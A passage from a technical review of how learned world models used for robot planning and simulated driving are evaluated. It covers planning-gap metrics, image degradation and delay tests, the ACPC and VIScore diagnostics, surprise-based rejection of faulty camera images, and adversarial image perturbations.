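The scoring rule can also make plans fail. Min and colleagues had LeWM's planner score 300 action sequences by their predicted outcomes, then scored the same sequences by the encodings of their real outcomes. On Push-T, the rank correlation between the scores and the true distance from the goal rose from 0.19 to 0.63. Better predictions would therefore help considerably, but the scores would still rank many plans incorrectly. In a cube-moving task, the scores were almost useless even with the real outcomes, so improving the predictor alone wouldn't fix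 them.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how such a score can fail. Beyond a true distance of about 120 units, the squared latent distance that the planner minimizes stopped increasing steadily, so moving away from the goal could lower it. Ranking four trained models by prediction accuracy gave the exact reverse of their ranking on distant goals. With only four models, chance would produce that order once in 24 times.

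Planning can also fail because of which predicted state the planner scores. A planner may look 25 steps ahead but execute only five actions before replanning, so it chooses those five for a final state that it may never reach. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang repaired planning on Push-T and TwoRoom by scoring the state at the end of the executed actions, which showed a problem they might otherwise have blamed on the model.

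### Acrobot: better predictions, no successes

To separate model errors from planner errors, a tester can run the same planner with the true dynamics. Hamon's world-model-eval-lab does this for Acrobot, a task in which two rods hang end to end and a motor at the joint between them has to swing them upright. The experiment in *Counterfactual Planning Gap* uses random shooting, which is simpler than CEM because it samples only once and does no refitting. It draws 50 random sequences of 15 motor commands, predicts the result of each and chooses the one predicted to raise the rods highest.

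For the learned dynamics, Hamon trained a small neural network on recordings of random motor commands. He increased the amount of training data in two steps and ran 150 episodes at each level, pooled from three random seeds:

| Training steps recorded | Prediction error on held-out data | Success with learned dynamics | Success with true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0651 | 0 of 150 | 40 of 150 |
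| 2,000 | 0.0233 | 0 of 150 | 40 of 150 |
| 20,000 | 0.0004 | 0 of 150 | 40 of 150 |

The prediction error fell by a factor of about 160, but the planner never succeeded with the learned dynamics. The table shows the error for one step, whereas the planner feeds each prediction back into the network up to 15 times. Small errors can therefore grow during a rollout, especially because a swinging double pendulum is very sensitive to small differences.

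### The Counterfactual Planning Gap

Hamon calls the difference between the two success rates the Counterfactual Planning Gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{success rate with true dynamics} - \text{success rate with learned dynamics}$$

For Acrobot, the gap is 40/150 − 0/150, or 26.7 percentage points. To calculate a 95% interval, Hamon uses the Agresti–Caffo method, which adds one success and one failure to each group. The adjusted rates are 41/152 (27.0%) and 1/152 (0.7%), and they differ by 26.3 points. The standard error is

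$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.270 \times 0.730}{152} + \frac{0.007 \times 0.993}{152}} \approx 0.037$$

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 19 to 33 points.

The adjustment matters most in small tests. Hamon's first run had three successes in ten episodes with the true dynamics and none in ten with the learned dynamics. The standard formula treats an observed rate of 0% as if it had no uncertainty, so its interval for the difference in success rate is 2 to 58 points, which suggests a clear difference. The adjusted interval is −6 to 56 points, which includes zero, so the run doesn't establish a difference.

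The software turns the interval into one of five verdicts:

| Interval for the gap | Success rates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Any | The learned model is the bottleneck |
| Entirely below zero | Any | The learned model outperforms the true dynamics |
| Includes zero | Both within 5 points of 0% | The planner is the bottleneck |
| Includes zero | Both within 5 points of 100% | The learned model is as good as the true dynamics |
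| Includes zero | Anything else | Inconclusive |

These labels are more definite than the evidence behind them. If both success rates are close to zero, the cause could also be an unreachable goal or a poor scoring rule. The labels also cover only success, not planning time. *Evaluating world models like they will ship* describes a small maze from the same project in which a planner reached the goal every time with either true or learned dynamics. But each call to the planner took 237 milliseconds with the learned model and 3 with the true dynamics, a difference that could make a robot's commands late.

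### Missing upright states

Hamon's main explanation for the Acrobot result is that the training data contained no upright positions. He measured uprightness as the sum of two cosines,

$$u = \cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2$$

which is −2 when both rods hang straight down and +2 when both stand upright. The planner with the true dynamics spent 20.2% of its steps above 1.0. In a recording of 2,000 steps with random commands, u never exceeded 0.865.

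The held-out data came from the same recordings as the training data, so the prediction error doesn't measure accuracy in upright positions either. More recordings of the same kind lower the error on hanging and gently swinging rods, but the network still has to extrapolate near the top. Hamon therefore recommends collecting data differently before building a larger network. He didn't report the same measurement for the 20,000-step recording, which may contain a few higher positions.

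A later experiment complicates this explanation. Hamon replaced random shooting with CEM, and success with the true dynamics rose to 88%. He also tried two other learned models: a network trained on the data TD-MPC2 collected while learning the task, and TD-MPC2's own predictor, trained for two million steps. Both had zero successes in 150 episodes.

TD-MPC2 is trained to swing the rods up, so its data probably includes more upright positions than random commands produce. If so, missing data can't be the whole explanation. The plans may also fail because errors accumulate over a rollout, or because of how the software connects TD-MPC2 to the planner. The planner's scoring rule needs joint angles, but TD-MPC2 predicts latent states and has no built-in way to convert them back into angles, so any added conversion could introduce error.

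The learned models' zero success rates also make Acrobot unsuitable for testing their robustness. When Hamon deleted five actions from the planner's queue once per episode, success fell from 88% to 82% with the true dynamics and stayed at zero with the learned models. The gap between the true dynamics and the learned models shrank by six points, although neither learned model had improved.

### An inconclusive result on Cartpole

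Hamon repeated the comparison on Cartpole, in which a moving cart has to swing up a pole. This time, TD-MPC2's predictor had some successes. The table shows results for a larger and a smaller version, both trained for one million steps and tested in 30 episodes per condition:

| TD-MPC2 version | Planner | True dynamics | Learned dynamics | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Random shooting | 90% | 20% | 70 (47 to 84) |
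| Larger | CEM | 50% | 13% | 37 (13 to 56) |
| Smaller | Random shooting | 90% | 50% | 40 (17 to 58) |
| Smaller | CEM | 50% | 53% | −3 (−28 to 21) |

In the last row, the interval includes zero, so the verdict is "inconclusive". The learned model could still lower the planner's success rate by 21 points, so the result doesn't establish that the model is as good as the true dynamics.

The smaller model also succeeded about equally often with both planners, at 50% and 53%. Its gap disappeared under CEM because CEM did much worse than random shooting when both used the true dynamics. The gap therefore depends on the planner as well as the model, although *Counterfactual Planning Gap* describes it as a property of the model because only the dynamics change between the two runs. A weak planner can hide a model's errors because it fails even with perfect predictions, so the gap, like the retention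 ratio, should be reported with both success rates.

The evidence comes from a single-author project that Hamon developed with an AI coding agent, and it covers only two simulated pendulum-like tasks. On Acrobot, the original planner failed in 73% of episodes even with the true dynamics. The method also requires a simulator that can supply those dynamics. On a physical robot, a more accurate simulator could replace the true dynamics, but its errors would affect the gap.

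### WorldModelGym: choosing from a fixed menu

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company, tests a model's decisions without running a planner. The model receives a short history of observations and five action sequences, four of them plausible and one random. It predicts the total reward of each, and the benchmark selects the sequence with the highest prediction. Reka has already run all five in the real environment, which here usually means a simulator, and can therefore calculate how much reward the choice gave up:

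$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{\text{best reward} - \text{reward of the chosen sequence}}{\text{best reward} - \text{reward of the random sequence}}$$

In Reka's example, a robot arm has to press a button. The best action sequence earns a reward of 620. Three others reach the button but barely press it, earning 272, 265 and 211, and a random one earns 33. A model that picks the sequence worth 272 has a regret of (620 − 272)/(620 − 33), or 0.59. Picking blindly among the five would give an average regret of 0.58, so a score well below 1 can still be no better than guessing. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling its score so that a random pick averages 1. It also takes its action sequences from the planner's search and runs each in the simulator.

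WorldModelGym has more than 100 tasks, including Atari games and robot manipulation, and has had a public leaderboard since July 2026. Reka's description explains the method but doesn't compare models, so it gives no estimate of how often accurate predictions lead to bad choices. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a fixed policy acted in the real environment but saw only the world model's predicted images, and the score was the share of its normal reward that it still earned. Reka designed that version partly because a planner's success rate depends on both the model's accuracy and the planner's tendency to exploit the model's errors.

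The fixed menu has the same advantage and needs only five rollouts per decision instead of thousands. But it also makes the test easier in one respect, because a model that scores driving through shut doors too highly will still choose correctly if none of the five sequences leads to a shut door. CEM, with 9,000 rollouts, is likely to find a plan that goes through one.

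## Degraded and outdated images: a drawer-opening planner

The Push-T tests changed the colours and shapes in the scene, but the planner always received sharp, current images. Real cameras also produce dark, blurred or late images. In *Beyond Task Success*, Lee and Zhang (2026) fed ten kinds of degraded images to a planner that uses DINO-WM, then measured the effect at four points between the camera and the end of the task.

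In the main test, a simulated robot arm has to move a drawer to the position shown in a goal image. The goal is 20 steps ahead, far enough for the planner to replan on the way. All conditions use the same 50 pairs of start and goal. With clean images, the robot succeeds on 30 of them (60%).

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combines a predictor with DINOv2, an existing image encoder that was left unchanged. The predictor takes the current frame and a short history of earlier frames as input. In the table, A, B and C are three frames in order, with C the newest.

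| Condition | Change to the images |
|---|---|
| Low light | Brightness falls to 20% |
| Overexposure | Brightness rises by a factor of 2.2, and bright areas turn white |
| Motion blur | Objects smear in one direction |
| Temporary occlusion | A patch of 45 by 45 pixels disappears for a while |
| Water drops | Eight drops distort 20% of the image for the whole episode |
| Random frame loss | Each new frame has a 40% chance of being lost, and the last valid frame takes its place |
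| Older frame replaced | A, B, C becomes A, A, C |
| Newest frame replaced | A, B, C becomes A, B, B |
| Five-step delay | The whole history is five steps old |
| Ten-step delay | The whole history is ten steps old |

The goal image stays clean throughout.

### Four measurements along the way

**Representation.** The first measurement is the distance between the latent states of the clean and degraded images. Lee and Zhang divide it by the distance the latent state normally moves in one step, so a value of 2 means that the degradation shifts the latent state as far as two ordinary steps.

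**Prediction.** The predictor then starts once from the clean history and once from the degraded one, with the same actions in both cases. The second measurement is the share of the initial difference that remains after five predictions:

$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{D_5}{D_{context}}$$

D_context is the difference between the two histories, and D_5 is the difference between the fifth predictions. If the actions differed, the predictions would diverge even if the images were identical.

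**Planning.** The researchers scored the same 300 sequences from CEM's first round with both histories, because two separate CEM searches would have compared different plans. They then recorded how the sequence that scored best with clean images (the "clean winner") ranked with degraded ones. A rank of 1 means the planner's first choice in this set stayed the same.

**Outcome.** Finally, the planner runs normally with clean and with degraded images, and the test compares the success rates.

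### Overexposure, a stale frame and a ten-step delay

The table shows the first three measurements for five of the conditions:

| Condition | Initial shift | Share remaining after five predictions | Median rank of the clean winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 1.384 | 5% | 1 |
| Overexposure | 2.224 | 8% | 1 |
| Random frame loss | 0.463 | 5% | 1 |
| Older frame replaced | 0.790 | 4% | 1 |
| Newest frame replaced | 0.792 | 57% | 19 |

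Overexposure shifts the latent state by more than two normal steps, but most of the difference disappears during the rollout. The plan that ranked first with the clean image stayed first in 34 of the 50 tasks and never fell below eighth. Although overexposure changed the planner's ranking only slightly, the success rate fell from 60% to 50%, a difference of five tasks.

Replacing the newest frame causes an initial shift only about a third as large, but more than half of that shift remains after the rollout, and the candidate ranked first with clean input drops to 19th. This had little or no effect on success. All five timing conditions together turned only four clean successes into failures, so replacing the newest frame can have caused failure in at most four of the 30.

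The ten-step delay disturbed the planner most. About 71% of the initial difference remained after five predictions, and the clean winner's median rank was 89.5. If the images carried no useful information, the rank would average about 150. With a five-step delay, 33% of the difference remained and the median rank was 32. But the success rate rose to 66% under both delays.

*Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* may help explain why the effect of overexposure fades. It follows one Push-T rollout in a DINO-WM with coarsely rounded weights. This model also uses three frames of history, so from the fourth prediction on, all three frames are its own predictions and the encoder's distortions no longer enter directly. Its latent error, compared with the unrounded model, fell from 1.449 after one prediction to 0.473 after five. The block regained its T shape, but the errors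 in its position and angle persisted. An outdated frame may cause this kind of position error, because it shows the arm in the wrong place but otherwise looks normal, so the predictor has no visual distortion to correct.

### Why the newest frame matters more

Suppose the gripper moves 2 cm between frames, so that A, B and C show it at 0, 2 and 4 cm. The two replacements then give the predictor these positions:

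| History | Positions in the three frames | Apparent current position |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 2, 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Older frame replaced | 0, 0, 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Newest frame replaced | 0, 2, 2 cm | 2 cm |

Each replacement swaps one frame for the one before it, so the initial shifts are nearly equal. But replacing the older frame only obscures how the gripper has been moving, while replacing the newest shows the gripper in the wrong place. If the gripper is at 4 cm and the replaced frame shows it at 2 cm, the predictor starts with a 2 cm error. When the next actions move the gripper 10 cm, it ends at 14 cm but the predictor expects it at 12 cm, so the error is still 2 cm at the end of the rollout.

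Results from Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the newest frame carries most of the information. On Push-T, DINO-WM succeeded 76% of the time with one frame, 88% with two and 92% with three. Older frames still matter because they help the model estimate speed and momentum. In the drawer-opening test, replacing an older frame removed the clean winner from first place in 22 of 50 tasks.

In a smaller experiment, Lee and Zhang took a fully delayed image history and restored only its newest frame, keeping the robot in the same physical state. In 7 of 10 cases, this moved the plan closer to the one the planner would have made with clean images. The median distance between the two plans fell by only 23%, perhaps partly because a fresh frame after two old ones makes the arm appear to jump. The researchers didn't let the robot continue from there, so the experiment doesn't show whether fresher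 images would have led to more successes.

### Lost frames that missed the planner

Random frame loss had little effect on the first three measurements, although 40% of the frames were lost. According to the exposure record, a lost frame entered the planner's history in 46 of the 50 tasks, but the newest frame was lost in only 21, which helps to explain the small effect.

The median rank of 1 is weak evidence that the planner tolerates frame loss. The newest frame was intact in 29 of the 50 tasks, which is enough to keep the median at 1 whatever happened in the other 21. To measure the effect of losing the newest frame, a tester should report those 21 tasks separately or replace the newest frame every time, as another of the ten conditions does.

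The actual delay can also differ from the one the tester set. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tested a simulated robot arm that follows plans from a language model instead of a world model. The sensor delays were set to about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. But the planner requested its image only half a second into the simulation, when no older image existed, so the delay was 0.5 seconds at every setting. In that time, the block had only dropped 2.5 cm onto the table, and the arm could still grasp it. Reporting only the settings would have implied that the robot tolerated a delay three times as long as the real one.

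### More successes with late images

The rise from 60% to 66% under delay amounts to three tasks. If, for example, four tasks changed from failure to success and one changed the other way, five fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. The 95% intervals for the paired differences included zero in all ten conditions. The study therefore establishes neither that delays help nor that they are harmless. The ten-point drop under overexposure is also inconclusive.

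Combining the conditions gives a somewhat clearer picture:

| | Five image-quality conditions | Five timing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean successes that became failures | 32 of 150 | 4 of 150 |
| Clean failures that became successes | 15 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

Failures turned into successes about equally often in both groups. Dark or blurred images are unlikely to help a robot, and CEM samples at random, so some of these gains are probably due to chance. Running the clean condition twice would show how many results change without any degradation.

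Poor image quality and poor timing differed mainly in how many successful tasks they turned into failures. Among tasks that succeeded with clean images, the final error grew about equally often, in 85 of 150 cases with poor image quality and 79 of 150 with poor timing. But it grew by at least 40 mm in 32 cases with poor image quality, compared with only 3 with poor timing. Poor image quality caused occasional large misses, while most other errors stayed within the task's tolerance. These totals count the same tasks five times, so they provide less evidence than 150 separate tasks would. A 2.2-fold increase in brightness and a ten-step delay also can't be measured on a common scale, so a harsher delay might have reversed the result.

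A planner can still succeed when its ranking of plans changes considerably, because several plans may reach the goal. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* tested this by executing every plan from the last round of a CEM search. With DINO-WM on Push-T and no replanning, the best-scoring plan succeeded in 61.8% of episodes, and a randomly chosen plan from the same round succeeded in 60.4%. By that round, the search had concentrated on promising plans. Lee and Zhang ranked plans from the first round, so later rounds and replanning could make up for a poor start.

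The task probably matters as well. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, tested agents based on Dreamer, a method that trains a policy inside a world model. Images arrived about 20 steps late in episodes of only 50 steps. One agent simply used the latest image it had, while another took the delay into account:

| Task | Latest available image | Delay-aware agent |
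|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Reach a position | 25% | 100% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 12% | 91% |
| Slide a plate | 5% | 45% |

A drawer moves along a single line and stays put until something pushes it, so an old image may still be good enough. The delay-aware agent starts from the last complete part of its history and updates the latent state with each image that has arrived. Where an image is missing, it uses its world model's predictor and the recorded action instead. When a late image arrives, the agent goes back to the time the image was taken and recalculates the latent states from there.

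Other robots cope much worse with late images. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), six robot policies that normally succeeded in 92% to 99% of trials fell to between 17% and 35% when one of their two cameras delivered outdated images. In the benchmark's trials on a real arm, the effect depended heavily on the task. When the external camera lagged by one replanning cycle, a vision-language-action model called π0.5 dropped from 10 successes in 10 trials to 2 when it had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, but it still succeeded every time when it only had to move a box from one side to the other.

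### A cube task and a second model

Lee and Zhang repeated three conditions on tasks in which the arm must move a cube, this time with both DINO-WM and LeWM. They tested each model only on the tasks it had solved with clean images, 17 for DINO-WM and 15 for LeWM.

| Model | Condition | Initial shift | Share remaining | Median rank of the clean winner | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Low light | 2.46 | 23% | 2 | 8 of 17 |
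| DINO-WM | Motion blur | 4.69 | 10% | 3 | 14 of 17 |
| DINO-WM | Ten-step delay | 1.88 | 95% | 93.5 | 14 of 17 |
| LeWM | Low light | 7.13 | 85% | 93 | 2 of 15 |
| LeWM | Motion blur | 0.142 | 95% | 2 | 11 of 15 |
| LeWM | Ten-step delay | 3.95 | 99% | 157 | 12 of 15 |

In DINO-WM, motion blur caused a larger initial shift than low light but far fewer failures. LeWM was much more sensitive to low light than DINO-WM. This may be because LeWM learned its encoder only from recordings of the task, while DINO-WM's encoder, DINOv2, was trained on a large and varied collection of images. Two models are too few to tell. The share remaining can be misleading without the initial shift. Under motion blur, nearly all of LeWM's shift remained, but it was so small that the ranking hardly changed.

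The delay results overstate how well the models tolerate delays, because the delay didn't reach the planner in every task. It affected 12 of DINO-WM's 17 tasks, and 9 of those succeeded. It affected only 5 of LeWM's 15 tasks, and 2 of those succeeded. All the unaffected tasks succeeded, which raised LeWM's success rate under delay from 40% to 80%. The 80% is therefore a poor measure of LeWM's tolerance for delays, and five tasks are too few to give a reliable rate.

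The selection of tasks biases the results in the opposite direction. Each model starts at 100%, so chance can only lower its success rate. The cube results therefore can't be compared directly with the rise on the drawer task.

### ACPC: does a perturbation change the predictions?

Two other diagnostics also look inside the planner, with different aims. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, propose a measure known as ACPC. Like the second measurement in the drawer study, it rolls a clean and a perturbed history forward with the same actions. With equal weight on each of H steps, it is

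$$ACPC = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\|\hat{s}_k - \tilde{s}_k\|^2}$$

where ŝ_k and s̃_k are the predicted latent states after k steps from the clean and the perturbed history. ACPC measures the size of the difference and doesn't divide it by the initial shift.

This distance limits how much the perturbation can change the prediction error. If the clean rollout has an error of 0.5 and ACPC is 0.2, the perturbed rollout's error must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A similar limit applies to the planner's costs. Suppose a plan's cost is the squared distance between its predicted endpoint and the goal. Without noise, the model predicts that plan 1 will end 2 units from the goal and plan 2 will end 3 units away, so their costs are 4 and 9. If noise shifts each predicted endpoint by at most 0.2, plan 1's cost is at most 2.2² = 4.84 and plan 2's is at least 2.8² = 7.84, so the planner still chooses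 plan 1. If the endpoints can shift by 0.6, the costs could become 6.76 and 5.76, and the planner would choose plan 2.

Predictions with a low ACPC can still be wrong, since both rollouts may be wrong in the same way. A low ACPC can also come from a collapsed encoder, as can a low prediction error. An and colleagues therefore add a second check, the share of cases in which rollouts from different states stay clearly further apart than rollouts from clean and noisy versions of the same state. To test this check, they trained LeWM on TwoRoom without the term that keeps latent states apart. This model appeared least sensitive to noise, but it passed the second check in only 7% of cases, compared with at least 97% for the normal models. Its success rate without noise was 33%.

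The two checks worked well together for ranking models. The researchers compared ordinary versions of LeWM with versions trained on noisy images, testing both on blurred and low-resolution images that neither had seen in training. In 22 of 24 comparisons, the checks correctly indicated whether the noise-trained version would plan clearly better. The researchers haven't tested whether a planner that uses ACPC while it runs would complete more tasks.

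### VIScore: is the model good enough to plan with?

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, assess a model without perturbing its images. Their score is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Veracity** is high if the error at the end of a rollout is small compared with the error that the task tolerates.
- **Influence** is high if different actions lead to clearly different predictions.
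- **Sobriety** is high if the planner rarely finds a plan that seems better than one known to work. The test takes an expert's recorded actions and uses the state they really reached as the goal. If the search finds other actions that supposedly get even closer, it has probably exploited an error in the model.

Across three tasks, VIScore had a rank correlation of 0.91 with success for models from training runs not used to design it. It takes about seven seconds per model, whereas a 50-episode planning test takes at least 20 times as long. But a model with a high VIScore may still fail in low light, because the score covers only clean images. A tester could use VIScore to choose a model and ACPC to find which camera faults alter its predictions.

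Neither diagnostic can replace a test of the whole task. On a cube task, VIScore's correlation with success was slightly negative, although the success rates varied too little for a reliable estimate. Wu and colleagues explain that success there depends on whether the gripper closes on the cube, which none of the three numbers measures. The drawer study's internal measurements also miss part of what determines success. They correctly identify outdated frames as the main disturbance to the planner's ranking, so an engineer could start by recording when each image was taken and predicting forward from there. But they would do little to predict the large misses that occurred with poor images. In 11 of the occlusion tasks, the first plan used clean images and the patch appeared only later. Two of these tasks still ended in a large miss, which no measurement of the first plan could have predicted.

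## Failing cameras in simulated driving: using the model's surprise as an alarm

In the drawer-opening study, the researchers could measure how far a dark or blurred image shifted the latent state because they also had the clean image. A car on the road has no clean image for comparison, but if it has a world model, it can predict what the image should show. A large mismatch between the prediction and the image may mean that a camera has failed. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses this mismatch to decide which images a driving agent should ignore.

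### How to calculate surprise

Most of their experiments use DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer whose latent state has two parts. One part, h_t, summarises the history, and the other, z_t, describes the current situation. The model estimates z_t twice. The estimate p uses only the history, while q also uses x_t, the encoded sensor input. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

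$$\text{surprise}_t = KL[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)] = \sum_z q(z) \ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

Surprise is zero if the new image leaves the prediction unchanged, and large if the image points to something the model had given almost no probability. DreamerV3's training reduces surprise, so it is normally small in familiar conditions. In the driving and navigation tests, surprise rose with the intensity of the noise.

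### Three cameras, one of them facing the sun

Suppose a car has three forward-facing cameras, and z_t has only two values, "road clear" and "road blocked". The model uses the history to predict a 5% probability that the road is blocked. Low sun then whites out the centre camera, and the encoder treats the white area as an obstacle.

The selection procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the surprise for each camera alone, with the other two images blanked out.
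2. Rank the cameras by surprise.
3. Starting with all three images, blank out the most surprising one, then the next, and calculate the surprise of what remains each time.
4. Use the latent state with the lowest surprise found in steps 1 and 3.

| Images used | Probability that the road is blocked | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3% | 0.005 |
| Centre (glare) | 90% | 2.38 |
| Right | 10% | 0.021 |
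| Left and right | 6% | 0.001 |

For the centre camera, the calculation is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.95) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.38. The left and right cameras together have the lowest surprise, so the car acts on their estimate and ignores the centre image.

This procedure needs at most 14 calculations for seven sensors, while trying every combination would take 127. In the driving tests, it usually performed about as well as the full search. A blank image is itself surprising to a model that hasn't been trained with missing inputs, so the researchers blanked out random sensors during training.

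### Results with several sensors

The researchers tested the procedure in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and in Safety Gymnasium, which gives simulated robots a reward for their task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour such as collisions.

| | CARLA | Safety Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Stop sign, right turn, four-lane driving | Reach a goal as a simple point robot or a car, press buttons |
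| Inputs | Front camera, lidar, collision sensor, four overhead maps | Overhead, front and dashboard views |
| Faults | Gaussian noise, glare, jitter, lag | Gaussian noise, glare, jitter, occlusion |

Glare turns the whole image nearly white, jitter randomly changes its brightness or contrast, and lag repeats old images for several steps. In CARLA, zero to five sensors failed at once, giving 72 combinations of task, fault and number of failures. At least one sensor always worked, and the agent received no information about the fault.

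The paper compares its method with three baselines: an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, one trained on images with Gaussian noise, and a "random masked encoder". The last is also trained with missing sensors but cannot select which ones to ignore, so it is the most useful comparison for judging the selection procedure.

In CARLA, the ordinary agent's score fell fastest as sensors failed, often to zero or below. The random masked encoder's score varied less, but it still had trouble with glare and lag. The surprise-based agent kept the highest scores overall and lost little under glare or jitter. With Gaussian noise, it did about as well as the agent trained on such noise. It was also the most robust agent in Safety Gymnasium. Zollicoffer and colleagues present these results mainly as graphs of scores and don't report success rates or retention ratios.

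Lag lowered every agent's score. But a surprise alarm may be slow to detect it, because in the drawer-opening study an outdated frame shifted the latent state far less than overexposure did.

The procedure would probably work less well in a real car than it did in CARLA. The simulator draws the overhead maps itself, and some of them show the traffic signals or the planned route. A real car whose front camera failed would rarely have such a good substitute.

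### A separate method for a single camera

With only one camera, the agent can't switch to another view, so Zollicoffer and colleagues use a different method. In its main version, the world model reconstructs the image from its latent state without using the history, and the program measures the average difference between the image and its reconstruction instead of using the surprise formula. The rejection threshold is five standard deviations from the average difference in normal driving.

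An image that passes the check goes straight to the agent. If an image fails, the program replaces it with a reconstruction that does use the history and checks that. If the reconstruction also fails, the agent ignores the image and continues from the predicted latent state until an acceptable image arrives. Errors can build up during this time, as in any rollout, so the program then realigns the latent state with the new image.

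The baselines were an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, a median filter that smooths the image, and HRSSM, a world model trained to suppress irrelevant detail. In CARLA's four-lane task, the rejection method had the highest scores for every fault shown. For all methods, corrupting a larger share of the images generally did more harm than corrupting each image more severely.

The researchers also tried two other rejection rules, one based on surprise and one using an image classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise. The table, from a supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, gives the average scores on the four-lane task with 75% of the images corrupted:

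| Rejection rule | Gaussian noise | Colour fringes | Jitter | Glare | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 242 | 106 | 72 | 100 | 276 |
| Classifier trained on Gaussian noise | 572 | −188 | −466 | −578 | 484 |

The classifier did much better than surprise on the fault it was trained on and on occlusion, but failed badly on the other three faults. Surprise gave mediocre but positive scores on all five, without training on any of them. Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 131 to 333 for surprise. When the share of corrupted images rose to 87.5%, the surprise-based scores ranged from −18 to 258, while the classifier's score under jitter fell to −1,237. A car maker that knows which faults to expect may therefore do better with a specialised detector for those, and could use surprise to detect other faults.

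### Cosmos: better-looking video

Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied the single-camera method to Cosmos Predict 2.5, NVIDIA's world model for generating video. They corrupted 75% of a video of a robot arm pouring a liquid and had Cosmos continue it. They flagged a frame as suspect if it differed too much from the next frame Cosmos generated from it.

Rejection raised the average quality score across five types of corruption from 0.755 to 0.810. The gain was largest for jitter (0.719 to 0.812) and smallest for occlusion (0.787 to 0.810). The comparison doesn't include a score for uncorrupted video, so it doesn't show how much of the lost quality the method restored.

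The score comes from PAI-Bench, a benchmark for generated video, and combines eight measures of visual appeal, sharpness, smooth motion, consistency over time and similarity to the last clean frame of the original video. It doesn't measure whether the right amount of liquid ends up in the glass, and no robot used the generated video to choose its actions. The result shows that rejecting bad frames can make the generated video look better, but it is weaker evidence than the driving scores.

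### A real barrier is surprising too

Suppose there is now a real barrier across the road. The left and centre cameras show it, and each gives a 90% probability of a blocked road. A lorry hides the barrier from the right camera, which still gives 10%. The surprise is 2.38 for the two correct cameras and 0.021 for the right one. The selection procedure therefore favours the only camera that can't see the barrier, and the car may drive into it.

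The experiments do not test whether an agent can distinguish an accident or a blockade from a sensor fault. The project page for *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* limits the question to whether an agent can recognise unreliable observations. The supplement treats accidents and blockades much like failed sensors, since the agent hasn't learned to handle any of them. In each case, the method is meant to keep the latent state stable so that the car can carry out a prescribed response, such as pulling over.

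In a driving demonstration of this idea, the failure rate was 100% without a prescribed response, 63% with one, and 8% when the agent also used the rejection method. The alarm is useful if another system can decide that the car should pull over, but surprise alone doesn't indicate whether to stop, find another route or wait for the glare to pass.

The researchers came closer to testing real changes with Crafter, a simple survival game. In one version, some of the normally harmless cows attacked the player. The agent scored higher when it ignored the most surprising views of the game, but it never had to decide whether an attacking cow was real or caused by a faulty display.

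*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) uses a similar signal for the opposite purpose. Its agent adds up how far the world model's prediction error exceeds its recent average. When the total indicates an abrupt change, the agent discards old training data and trains the model on new experience. After changes in gravity and simulated motor wear, it recovered faster than an agent that kept training on all its data, though each type of change had only three runs.

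The right response to the same alarm can therefore be to reject either the new observation or the old model. A robot facing a newly closed passage, as in the maze experiments, has to update its map, and it would never do so if it rejected every image of the closure. A lasting mismatch is some evidence of a real change, but dirt on a lens can also cause a mismatch for hours. Agreement between different kinds of sensor, such as a lidar and a camera that both detect a barrier, is stronger evidence because a fault in both is less likely, although heavy fog can affect the two at once.

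### Random noise and worst-case image changes

None of the faults in the CARLA tests targeted the agent's weaknesses. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared random noise with small image changes calculated to do as much harm as possible. They tested four Dreamer-type agents on 20 tasks, ten from the robot-arm benchmark Meta-World and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes balancing and walking. The calculations used full access to each agent's internals, so the results, like those from Robust-Gymnasium's adversarial mode, don't reflect ordinary use.

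The table shows each agent's average score over a range of change sizes. An average of 1 would mean a perfect score at every size. The harmful changes in this comparison are meant to disrupt the match between predicted and observed latent states.

| Agent | Meta-World: random | Meta-World: harmful | Control Suite: random | Control Suite: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
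| R2-Dreamer | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

On the Control Suite, performance under the harmful changes was about half that under random noise. On Meta-World, all four agents succeeded at least 97% of the time with clean images, so clean tests would not have revealed Dreamer-Pro's weakness.

Changes aimed at other parts of the agent were usually worse. Zhang and colleagues counted which kind did the most damage in each of the 80 combinations of agent and task:

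| Target | Most damaging in |
|---|---|
| Policy (two kinds of change) | 40 of 80 |
| Value, the estimate of future reward | 32 of 80 |
| Latent state | 4 of 80 |
| Predicted dynamics | 4 of 80 |

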